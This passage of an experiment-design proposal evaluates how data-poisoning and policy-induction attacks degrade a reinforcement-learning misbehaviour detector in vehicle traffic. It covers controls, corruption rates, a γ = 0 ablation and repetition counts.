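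Each attack should alter the same share of records, for example 1.5%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The experiment can follow *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), which corrupts observations, actions, rewards or next states in a set share of stored records, and then with a set probability during live training. The experiment should also match the size of the changes across attacks, perhaps by the average shift in the training target. No method of equating label changes with observation changes is perfect, so the experiment should test several sizes and report the results for each.

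Every version needs an unattacked control trained on the same traffic. After training, the researchers should stop the attack, freeze the detector and test it on clean messages with true labels. A second test on altered messages would measure momentary deception. Both tests should report missed detections and false alarms separately for each kind of misbehaviour, because a single average can hide an attack that makes the unit miss one kind entirely. Some detectors should train on traffic with far fewer misbehaving vehicles, since that share affects whether a unit that can't distinguish misbehaviour from normal traffic tends to miss it or raise false alarms.

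Training another set of detectors with γ = 0 would test whether error propagation causes policy induction's extra damage. The training target would then be the immediate reward alone, so no false value could pass from one state to another. The roadside unit's decisions barely affect its future, so it should still be able to learn the task. If the extra damage were just as large, propagation would not be the cause.

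If the gap between the two attacks disappeared when both altered the same share of records, the difference in coverage would probably explain it. If random noise did as much harm as crafted changes of the same size, the attacker's aim would matter little. If the detector trained under policy induction performed normally on clean messages, its low reward in training would have come mostly from altered messages deceiving it at the time.

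Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, which would be a reasonable minimum here. Each repetition should use different vehicles as well as different starting parameters. Messages from the same vehicle resemble one another, so thousands of messages from a few vehicles provide much less evidence than thousands of independent messages would.
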